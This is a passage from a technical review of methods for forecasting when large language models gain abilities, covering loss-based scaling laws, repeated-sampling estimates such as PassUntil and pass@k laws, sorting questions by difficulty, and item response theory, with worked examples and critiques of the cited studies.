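Finding the threshold η is harder. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each on at most 500 billion tokens. On the eight easier benchmarks these models followed the same curves as before, but on the other four they all stayed close to chance. No one could have learned from these scores alone that the threshold was 2.2. The researchers found it because some of their larger models had already crossed it.

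The threshold also depends on the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on general text relates to its task loss, varying one part of the training recipe at a time. Changing the training data shifted the relationship substantially. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference, and the tokenizer made little. Replacing the Llama architecture with Mamba, which processes sequences very differently, also had very little effect.

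Two Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, had the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of general text. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational value, had a task loss of 2.24 on MMLU, while the one trained on C4 had a task loss of 5.33. A forecaster who fitted the conversion from general-text loss to task loss on one dataset and applied it to a model trained on the other would be badly wrong.

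One possible remedy is to use more than one loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) compares mixtures of training data, so it cannot hold the data fixed. It puts a weighted sum of many validation losses into the sigmoid and reports low errors on all 14 benchmarks tested. An accurate fit required more than 200 validation sets. The weights must still be fitted to models whose scores vary, so the method helps when the data changes, but not when no available model has the ability.

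In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that models with nearly the same loss can differ in ability, even when trained on the same data. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which was 3.196 in one experiment. An ordinary model reached 3.204. The researchers trained a second model of the same architecture with an added objective meant to make it worse at other tasks, and it reached 3.206. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations. On one task, the classifier scored 49.2% for the ordinary model and 42.3% for the altered one.

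Less contrived changes had similar effects. Models kept improving on the tasks when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. The gain from size was 6.9 points on one kind of artificial text, but only 2.0 points on more realistic text written by a language model. Liu and colleagues explain these results by the flatness of the solution, or how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Continued training tends to find flatter solutions, and larger models have more of them available.

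Du and colleagues reply that this work concerns models close to the lowest possible loss, whereas large language models are usually far from it. They add that Liu and colleagues trained a classifier or fine-tuned the model for each task instead of prompting it. Both points make the experiments less informative about ordinary forecasts. The experiments still prove that loss does not logically determine ability, and the reply would weaken if developers trained models much closer to that minimum.

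The evidence so far supports using loss as a guide to ability when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues (2026) adopt this as a working assumption, but note that it can be hard to know in advance which abilities go with a given loss.

### When every small model is at chance

Task loss can follow a smooth law even when none of the models has the ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a series of Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, but the formula described their task loss as well as it did on other tests. Pre-emergence models alone can therefore be enough to predict task loss, but not to predict scores from that loss, because their own scores do not show where the sigmoid starts to rise.

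Flat scores fit many curves, as with the hinge formula. If every ladder model has a task loss of 1.0 or more and scores 25%, a sigmoid with k = 20 that rises from 25% to 100% could have its midpoint at 0.7 or at 0.5. For a target model with a loss of 0.6, the first curve predicts 91% and the second 34%. Adding an artificial point at zero loss and perfect accuracy would not help choose between the curves, since both pass through it.

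Bhagia and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed the question format. For their main results, they calculated the loss on the text of each option separately and took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. The largest ladder model already scored about 36% on MMLU in this format. When they used the more familiar format, which lists all the options and asks for a letter, all 16 ladder models scored at chance on every task, so the researchers could not fit the sigmoid.

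They turned instead to early checkpoints of the two target models. In the letter format, accuracy stayed at chance early in training, rose rapidly and then climbed steadily. The rapid rise came at the same point on every task, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B model. This suggests that during the rise the models were learning how to answer with a letter rather than learning each subject. No sigmoid fitted the whole pattern, so the researchers used only the steady phase. They also had to fit each model separately, because the two models followed different curves of accuracy against task loss.

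Forecasters can also get a usable signal from weak models in other ways. They can sample many answers to each question to measure very low pass rates, or look separately at easier questions on which small models may already be improving. Fine-tuning or hints can raise a weak model's score above chance, but the forecaster must then work out where the ability would emerge without that help. Stronger models from other developers can supply the missing part of the conversion, provided differences in training data do not distort the comparison. Waiting for the target's own checkpoints requires the fewest assumptions but gives the least warning. For the 7B model, Bhagia and colleagues used checkpoints from between 18% and 48% of the way through training.

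## Can repeated sampling detect an ability before it shows in ordinary tests?

A model that nearly always fails a problem may still solve it once in many thousands of attempts. A tester who samples that many answers can measure steady improvement among models that would all score zero on an ordinary test. The method needs open-ended answers and an automatic checker. So far, forecasts based on it either reach only a short way ahead or have wide errors.

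### What an ordinary test can register

HumanEval, a widely used coding test, has 164 programming problems, each with unit tests that run the model's code and check the result. If a model answers each problem once, its lowest possible score above zero is 1/164, or about 0.6%. Suppose the model's pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, is 1 in 100,000 on every problem. It then has about a 0.16% chance of solving at least one of the 164 problems.

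With 100,000 attempts at every problem, the same model would succeed about 164 times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a test's resolution as the smallest difference in pass rate it can detect. They first tried heavy sampling on four open models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using questions from two BIG-bench tasks. In Emoji Movie, the model names the film that a row of emojis describes, and in Date Understanding, it works out a date. Both tasks are hard for models of this size, but with up to 10,000 attempts per question, the models solved most questions at least once.

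### How PassUntil works

A fixed number of attempts per problem is wasteful on easy problems and may be too few for hard ones. In PassUntil, Hu and colleagues' method, the tester samples and checks one answer at a time until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. The model's benchmark score is the average of these estimates across problems.

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. They also cap K, at 10,000 on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other tasks, because a model might never solve some problems. The cap limits how low a pass rate they can reliably detect. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no success in 100,000 attempts, and a 90% chance of producing none in 10,000.

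The ratio r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. It is unreliable when r is small because an early lucky success inflates it. If the true pass rate is 1%, the estimate averages 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. When r is 2 or more, a tester can remove this bias by using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

### A scaling law for pass rates

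To forecast a larger model's pass rate, Hu and colleagues derive a formula from the scaling law for loss. They assume that the loss on token i of the correct answer falls with the number of parameters N as c_i·N^(−α_i), plus a floor. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the losses add up. Three more assumptions simplify the sum:

- One correct answer is far more probable than any other, so its probability stands for the pass rate.
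- The floor is zero for every token, because a strong enough model could solve the problem.
- Every token's loss falls at the same rate, so a single α replaces all the α_i.

If c is the sum of the c_i, the pass rate (PU, for PassUntil) is

PU = exp(−cN^−α).

This has the same form as the exact-match formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used in 2023. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log PU) = log c − α log N,

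which is a straight line when log(−log PU) is plotted against log N. The forecaster fits the line to small models and extends it. An ordinary test gives nothing to plot for a model that scores zero, but heavy sampling can give the same model a small, usable score.

The curve fitted to one set of models' pass rates on HumanEval is PU = exp(−3.54N^−0.29), where PU is the pass rate and N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a pass rate of 0.009% for a model with 36 million parameters, 4.4% for 1.54 billion and 6.5% for 2.45 billion.

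### The forecasts for a 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. Each series had seven sizes, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The researchers used the six smaller models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, to forecast the largest model's score.

They made each forecast in two ways. The simpler way was to average each model's pass rates over the benchmark and fit one line to the averages. The other was to fit a separate curve to each problem and average the forecasts, because benchmark averages can mislead when problems differ in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving little room to grow. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next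 three had pass rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%.

Some problems had too few successes to fit a separate curve. For these, Hu and colleagues used the model's total loss on the reference answer, L, which they could measure without any successes. On HumanEval, they found that −log PU was about 0.22L. If a reference program has a total loss of 50 nats, the model generates that exact program with a probability of only 2 × 10^−22, but the relation predicts a pass rate of about 1 in 60,000. This is probably because many other programs pass the same unit tests, contrary to the assumption that one answer dominates. On Date Understanding, where the answer is a single date, the factor was 0.96.

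| Test | Training data | Actual score | Forecast from averages | Error | Forecast problem by problem | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9.3% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21.3% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9.0% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | −8.7% | 0.311% | +19.3% |

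The errors are relative to the actual score. The paper's abstract highlights the 0.05% error, which is the best of eight results. The same method missed by 2.9% on that test for the other series, and by 19.3% on Emoji Movie, which was worse than the simpler method's error. Fitting problem by problem reduced the error in the other three rows.

The forecasts also extrapolated a short way, since the largest model used only about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest. On HumanEval, assuming no improvement over the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fitted 4.4% would have given a forecast 26% too low. An error of 9% is smaller, but still about a third of the whole change.

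None of the four rows shows a forecast of an emergence point. On HumanEval, the 1.5-billion-parameter code model could solve about 7 of the 164 problems with one attempt at each, so improvement was visible without heavy sampling. On the other two tasks, even the largest model's pass rate was too low for an ordinary test to detect. At a pass rate of 0.346%, it would probably have answered none of the 47 Date Understanding questions correctly with one attempt at each. PassUntil correctly detected and extended a trend that an ordinary test would have missed, but none of the models was large enough to show whether the trend leads to a visible ability at the predicted size.

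Extending the curve that far would be risky. The published fit for Date Understanding is PU = exp(−6.53N^−0.17), which reaches a pass rate of 10% at about 460 billion parameters. Trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need about 35,000 times the compute of the largest model in the study. The exponent is rounded to two decimal places, and that alone means the required size could be anywhere from about 390 to 550 billion parameters.

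### When growth speeds up

Some abilities do not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning, which require a model to follow an odd pattern from a few examples. In one task, the model must rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight tasks, the plot of log(−log PU) against log N curved downwards, so α grew with model size, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape.

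A forecaster who fits a straight line to the early part of such a curve will underestimate how well larger models perform. Hu and colleagues prove that a common explanation of emergence, that hard tasks need several steps in a row, would bend the curve the other way. If each step follows the task law, the values of −log P for the steps add up. The steps that improve quickly soon contribute almost nothing to the sum, and the slowest step then limits progress. Growth therefore slows unless all the steps improve at the same rate.

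Their alternative is that a network contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task, and that the best one determines the result. A circuit that improves slowly may be the best in small models, and one that improves quickly may overtake it in large ones. In a made-up example that uses the same two components for both cases, component A has −log P = 6N^−0.1 and component B has −log P = 6N^−1, with N in billions.

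| Parameters | −log P for A | −log P for B | Pass rate if the task needs both | Pass rate if the better one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 7.6 | 60 | practically 0 | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| 10 billion | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.47% | 55% |

If the task needs both components, the first tenfold increase in size divides −log PU by 5.6, and the second divides it by only 2.2. If the better component alone is enough, the first increase divides it by 1.3 and the second by 10. In that case, a forecaster with models of up to 1 billion parameters would see a straight line and predict a pass rate of 0.85% at 10 billion, but the true rate would be 55%. No practical amount of sampling at 0.1 billion parameters would reveal component B, because its pass rate there is about 10^−26.

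The evidence for competing circuits is thin. Hu and colleagues fitted a curve that combines two circuits, and it matched the scores better than a straight line did. But the curve has four adjustable constants where the line has two, and there were at most seven models and only 20 questions per task. On one of the five tasks, in which a minus sign stands for addition, larger models did worse. Hu and colleagues call their own test of the hypothesis superficial and say that they only fitted the accelerating curves and did not predict them.

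### Power laws in the number of attempts

Later work on repeated sampling mostly uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. Over a whole benchmark, however, −log(pass@k) often falls only as a power law, ak^−b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to the spread of pass rates among problems.

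Suppose the pass rates of a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing k times in a row is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. For a single problem with a pass rate of 50%, the chance of failing 9 times is 0.2%. The failures that remain after many attempts come mostly from problems with very low pass rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears if the density of pass rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. They tested this on 128 competition mathematics problems with the open Pythia models. The average curve followed a power law, although the curve for each problem fell exponentially.

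Because of this link, a tester can estimate very low pass rates without waiting for a success on every problem. Schaeffer and colleagues measure the share of problems with no success in n attempts, then choose a distribution of pass rates that puts the same share below 1/n. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth that of an ordinary straight-line fit.

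On real data, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this method consistently underestimates pass@k for large k, while straight-line fits often predict pass rates above 100%. They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, directly to the counts of successes and attempts. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Their predictions came closest of the three methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. They could not check predictions of pass rates below about 1 in 10,000, which matter most for forecasting emergence.

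These methods reduce the compute needed to measure one model. They don't predict how a larger model will do, because that requires a law that also includes training.

### Forecasting pass rates across larger gaps

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a joint law for training compute C and the number of attempts k on HumanEval:

log(−log pass@k) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k.

The last term accounts for the possibility that extra attempts can help strong models more than weak ones. They fitted the law to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOPs with up to 32 attempts. Its mean error on held-out runs and attempt counts was 7.9% of the actual value, or 2.8 percentage points. Their direct formula for a single attempt had an error of 5.1%, but it relied on runs that already beat chance, so this forecast came after emergence.

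Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested much larger gaps in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning about five orders of magnitude of compute. Each model tried 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They planned to sample at least 16,384 attempts per problem, and to continue until the model reached 10 successes or 32,768 attempts.

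They compared three laws for −log(pass@k). The first uses training compute, in the form E + A/C^α. The second has separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the Chinchilla formula. The third uses the probability the model assigns to a reference solution. They fitted each law to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted −log(pass@k) for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, and raised the limit step by step.

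On GSM8K, the compute law predicted reliably for k = 1 and k = 100 only when the largest checkpoint in the fit was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, the limit was about 30. With more distant checkpoints, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable. The other two laws predicted about equally well.

A factor of 100 is far more than the 2.5 in the PassUntil test, but the errors are also larger than they look. For k = 1 and k = 100, the relative error in −log(pass@k) levelled off at about 10%. If the true pass rate is 1%, an error of that size gives a forecast of either 0.6% or 1.6%. On the same scale, the 19% miss on Emoji Movie would be an error of only 3%.

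The law based on reference solutions had one advantage, which was that its constants stayed stable on GSM8K even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, however, its exponent was stable over a factor of only about 100, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why the two benchmarks differ. To apply this law to a model that does not yet exist, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability that the model will assign to the reference solutions.

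The fits also cast doubt on PassUntil's assumption of a zero floor. For single attempts on GSM8K, the compute law had a floor of about 2, which implies that models built this way would never pass more than about 14% of the time. The floor disappeared at around 100 attempts. It may partly reflect the Pythia training recipe, since Pythia is the only model family in the study. If the floor is real, a line that assumes no floor will overestimate the pass rates of large models.

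Researchers now also use similar laws to plan training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines pass@k with the Chinchilla formula to choose the best model size when users will sample many answers. OpenAI's earlier forecast for GPT-4 also used a power law for −log pass rates.

### Cost, checkers and multiple-choice tests

The average number of attempts needed for one success is the inverse of the pass rate, so a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 attempts and a pass rate of 1 in a billion takes a billion. Repeated sampling can therefore detect only abilities that weak models already have to a small degree. Giving a model hints that raise its pass rate can reveal an ability with less compute.

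Schaeffer and colleagues collected about 500 million answers on GSM8K and 400 million on MATH. They estimate that the GSM8K answers took at least 81,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, costing more than $112,000. However, their calculation uses 320,000 attempts per problem, while the figure they state is 32,000. With the stated figure, the minimum is about 8,100 hours and $11,000. A large developer could afford that, but it covers only 128 problems with short answers.

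The method also needs a very accurate automatic checker, because nobody can grade hundreds of millions of answers by hand. A checker that wrongly accepts 1 answer in 10,000 will hide a true pass rate of 1 in 100,000. Hu and colleagues had this problem with Emoji Movie, where they counted an answer as correct if it contained the film's title. Some titles, such as "It" and "Big", are common words that a model may write by accident, and the pass rate on these questions had little to do with model size, so they removed 9 of the 50 questions. They also removed 3 of 50 from Date Understanding because the question contained the answer. Code and arithmetic are easy to check with unit tests and exact answers, but many abilities that matter for safety have no such check.

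On multiple-choice tests where guessing scores 25%, random variation in the score hides small improvements. To measure a rise of 1 correct answer in 100,000, a tester would need nearly 2 billion answers just to make the standard error as small as the rise. Hu and colleagues restrict PassUntil to tasks on which guessing scores zero, and leave other tasks to future work.

More samples would not solve the problem. When the answer is a single letter, a tester can read its probability directly from the model without sampling, and even that probability stayed flat on MMLU in Du and colleagues' pre-emergence models.

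## What does sorting test questions by difficulty add to a forecast?

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while the scores on its easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy, half are hard, and four models get these scores:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
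| 10^21 | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| 10^22 | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| 10^23 | 45% | 22% | 33.5% |

On the test as a whole, the first three models appear to be guessing. A forecaster who splits the questions by difficulty can see two opposing trends, but extending both in straight lines would not help, because they would keep cancelling out. The average rises only once scores on the easy questions recover, so the forecaster has to predict that recovery.

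Sorting questions by difficulty has made forecasts somewhat more accurate on tests where small models can already solve many of the questions. The evidence that it can predict an emergence point is much weaker.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo examined the results of 56 models and report opposite trends of this kind in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, and also studied five BIG-bench tasks. They measured performance with a target-conditioned Brier score, which depends on

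(1 − p)²,

where p is the probability that the model gives the right option. Lower is better, as with the ordinary Brier score, but this version ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

As models grew, performance on hard questions followed a U, falling and then rising. Performance on easy questions followed an inverted U, rising and then falling, before it began to improve steadily. The two trends at first offset each other, so overall performance stagnated. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

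Wu and Lo explain the U by suggesting that a hard question may contain an easier "distractor" task that leads to the wrong answer. For example, when asked which of four animals is not a mammal, a small model guesses, a medium-sized one recognizes the mammals and picks one of them, and a large one takes account of the word "not". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides some independent support, noting that performance on most winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, turned out to be U-shaped once researchers tested still larger models. But the same paper also describes a U with a different cause. In small networks trained to count, accuracy averaged over many training runs was U-shaped in network width, but accuracy in the successful runs alone improved steadily.

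Wu and Lo compare performance on the easy questions to double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. The rise usually comes when a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Large language models are rarely near that point, so the comparison is loose.

### The Slice-and-Sandwich forecast

Wu and Lo turn the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They sort the questions into three groups by difficulty. Using only models below a compute threshold, they fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores and one of degree 2 to the hard group's. Degree 2 is enough for the hard group because its scores follow a U, which has a single turn, while the easy group's scores turn at least twice. The score for the whole test should lie between the two curves, so they average the curves and convert the result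 into accuracy.

Berti and colleagues describe the results on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian questions as better than those of sigmoid-based scaling laws. A sigmoid is a weak baseline here, because many sigmoids fit flat scores equally well. Wu and Lo plot their forecasts but give no table of errors, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The threshold is a more serious problem, because Wu and Lo set it by hand using data that already show the rise. A real forecaster would not know whether the available models stop just short of the emergence point, where the easy questions may have started to recover, or far below it, where they may not have.

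High-degree polynomials also extrapolate badly. Suppose a forecaster fits a degree-5 curve through the scores of six models spaced evenly in log compute. If the fourth model's score is off by 0.01, the forecast changes by 0.20 one step beyond the largest model and by 1.05 two steps beyond it, more than the whole range of the score. For a degree-2 curve through three models, the same error in the middle score changes the two forecasts by only 0.03 and 0.08. Fitting many more models, as Wu and Lo do, averages out some of the noise. But a polynomial can still go below 0 or above 1, and the forecast depends on its direction just beyond the data, which is the part the data determine least.

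### Can sorting create the pattern?

Wu and Lo judge a question's difficulty by the scores of the same small models whose trends they then plot. This circularity can produce opposite trends from pure noise. Suppose ten models answer a four-option test at random, and a researcher sorts the questions by how many of the ten got them right. The models average about 40% on the easiest third and about 11% on the hardest third. An eleventh model that also answers at random will score about 25% on both. On a graph, accuracy would seem to fall on the easy questions and rise on the hard ones, even though all eleven models were equally likely to get any question right.

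Shared guessing habits could produce both the curves and the final reversal. If models of similar size tend to make the same guesses, the medium-sized ones will agree most with the average used for sorting. The easy group's scores would then peak in the middle of the size range, and the hard group's would dip there. Weak models do strongly favor certain answers. In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, one model at chance level mostly answered D and another mostly C. Questions whose correct letter small models favor would look easy until larger models stopped favoring it.

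This doesn't prove that Wu and Lo's pattern is an artefact, but the pattern needs a test in which the sorting and the plotted scores come from different sources. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, recalculates the difficulty groups before scoring each of its 17 models, using only the other 16. This removes the model's direct influence on the sorting, but not the influence of tendencies it shares with the others.

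*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the circularity by using difficulty labels that people assigned independently of the models. But people and models find different questions hard. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) found that the error rates of a nationwide group of human test-takers explained only 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy from question to question, though this was nearly twice as much as the examiners' point values explained.

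Studies of single questions confirm that some scores worsen with scale. In the most careful of these, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of Google's BERT model ten times each, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned every copy five times. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two models of the same size that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of the questions, though their overall accuracy was almost identical. To measure this noise, the researchers made two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. After allowing for the noise, they concluded that the largest model was worse than the smallest on at least 4% of the questions, though its overall accuracy was 10 percentage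 points higher.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure for more recent models, with larger ones doing worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) found much more change in models that answer questions about images. It tracked each question across each series of models and selected the cases where average accuracy was below 20%. Between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, the probability of the right option rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of these cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%. The average gain was only 0.014. Opposite trends can therefore cancel out within a group of hard questions as well as between hard and easy ones, and sorting by difficulty alone would not separate them.

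### Grouping questions by how they improve

To forecast GPT-4's score on coding problems, OpenAI sorted the problems into six difficulty buckets. PassUntil can fit each problem separately. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) instead group questions by their whole history of improvement. Each group is large enough to average out noise, but its questions are similar enough to share one curve.

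Grouping questions of similar difficulty helps because a formula that converts loss to probability for one question may not work for an average. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 nats on the answer to one question and 4.6 nats on the answer to another. Its probabilities of answering correctly are about 90% and 1%, which average 46%. Applying the formula to the average loss of 2.35 nats gives only 9.5%. This error is smaller when the losses within a group are closer together.

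The method begins with eight models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Each model answers every question 100 times, and the checkpoints just before and after it do the same to reduce noise. A question's eight pass rates, in order of model size, form its difficulty vector. For example, the larger models are starting to master a question with the vector (0, 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.60, 0.75).

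A clustering algorithm then groups questions whose vectors are close together. It limits how far a question can be from the centre of its cluster, and requires at least ten questions per cluster. For each cluster, Xu and colleagues fit accuracy y to training compute C:

y(C) = g + (1 − g)e^(−aC^(−b) − c).

Here g is the score from guessing, a and b control how accuracy rises, and c sets the ceiling. If g is zero and c is 1, accuracy can never exceed 37%. The researchers drop clusters that show almost no growth or have a very low ceiling. They extrapolate the rest and average the results, weighting each cluster by its size.

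The last step converts this forecast for the predictable questions into one for the full benchmark. Xu and colleagues relate the two scores with a smooth curve, which they fit to the small models and one anchor, Alibaba's open model Qwen2-72B. The curve must pass through the point where both scores are 0% and the point where both are 100%.

They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter model trained with about 27 times the compute of the largest of the small models. The table gives errors in percentage points over eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last row, calculated from the published scores, gives the errors a forecaster would make by using Qwen2-72B's results as the forecast.

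| Forecast | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, with the anchor | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Clustering, without the anchor | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| One direct formula for the whole benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| The same formula, with the anchor | 3.08 | 6.42 |
| Forecast through training loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Qwen2-72B's own scores | 2.62 | 5.96 |

The full method is clearly the most accurate, but most of its advantage depends on the anchor. Without the anchor, clustering improves on the direct formula by less than half a point and does no better than copying Qwen2-72B's score. Copying is not a real alternative, because a forecaster could not have known beforehand that the target would score so close to Qwen2-72B. But its accuracy does show how much information the anchor supplies, since an existing model about as strong as the target marks the part of the conversion curve that the small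 models cannot reach. Developers of the first model at a new level of ability would have no such anchor.

The choice of clustering algorithm also affects the error. Ordinary k-means gave a mean error of 3.06 points, about the same as the direct formula. Xu and colleagues compared the algorithms by their errors on the target model itself, but a developer has to choose one before the result is known. On a second target, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the mean error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11.

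Clustering suits benchmarks that small models can already partly solve. Before clustering, Xu and colleagues remove every question that no small model solved in 100 attempts, because they cannot estimate when such questions will emerge. The conversion curve accounts for these questions only by assuming that they keep the same relation to the predictable ones. On BBH, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, only 53% of the questions were predictable. The researchers also leave out multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, and advise against their method when the small models are very weak. In those cases they recommend fits to single questions, such as PassUntil's.

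### Item response theory

Sorting puts questions into a few groups. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, instead gives each question its own place on a continuous scale and puts the test-takers on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and z is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The discrimination d measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the probability is 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3. The one-parameter version, or Rasch model, gives every question the same d.

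In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues found that language models' ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A forecaster can extend the line to predict a model's ability, use that ability to calculate P for every question, and average the results. In the made-up example below, each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to ability, and both questions have a d of 1.

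| Training compute (FLOPs) | Ability | Easy question (z = 0) | Hard question (z = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10^21 | 2 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 10^22 | 4 | 98% | 12% |
| 10^23 | 6 | 99.8% | 50% |

The two weakest models almost never solve the hard question, but their results on the easy one are enough to work out the line for ability and predict that the hard question will reach 50% at 10^23 FLOPs. This is close to what a forecaster of emergence needs, but it requires knowing the hard question's difficulty, z. If no available model can solve the question, z could be 6 or 12, which in this example changes the predicted compute by a factor of 1,000.

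*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found that difficulties estimated from 12 models barely change when any one model is left out. This suggests that the estimates are stable for questions that some models can solve, but it does not test whether weak models alone give the same difficulties as strong ones. If d is positive, the formula also assumes that a more able model never does worse on a question. If Wu and Lo's inverted U is real, item response theory misdescribes easy questions at the stage where scores are flat.

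### What Item Response Scaling Laws gains

Truong and colleagues tested the approach on 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. The tests were ten multiple-choice benchmarks with 37,682 questions in total. They used the models trained on five of the mixtures to estimate d and z for every question, a step called calibration. For the other 20 mixtures, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from 50 questions per benchmark. An algorithm chose these one at a time, each time taking the question that would reveal most about the checkpoint's ability.

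They also replaced right-or-wrong results with the probability of the right option, which contains more information. In a simulation of the one-parameter version with 100 questions, recovering the difficulties took only two test-takers when using probabilities, but at least 64 when using right-or-wrong answers.

The forecasting task was to use smaller models to predict which of two data mixtures would give higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. The method matched an ordinary scaling law fitted to the probability of the right option on MMLU and the two sets of ARC science questions, and did better than it on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to questions that are too similar. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge,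 and a test whose questions are all equally hard gives little information about a model's ability. Ranking two mixtures correctly is easier than predicting the score of either, so these results can't be compared directly with the errors in Xu and colleagues' study.

The clearest gain is that each new model has to answer fewer questions. Using 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks means testing a model on 500 questions, which is 98.7% fewer than the full set. The paper reports a 99.9% reduction because it compares the 50 questions for one benchmark with the total for all ten. Neither figure includes calibration, which needs full results from the models in the other five mixtures, so the overall reduction in testing grows with the number of new models a developer tests on the same questions.

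Truong and colleagues also estimated ability from the easier part of each benchmark alone, then predicted scores on the harder part. The predicted curves followed the real ones closely, and abilities measured on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge correlated at 0.99. The experiment shows that a known difficulty carries over to new models trained on different data. It does not show that easy questions alone can forecast performance on hard ones, because the calibration models had already answered the hard questions, and some of those models were the same size as the target.

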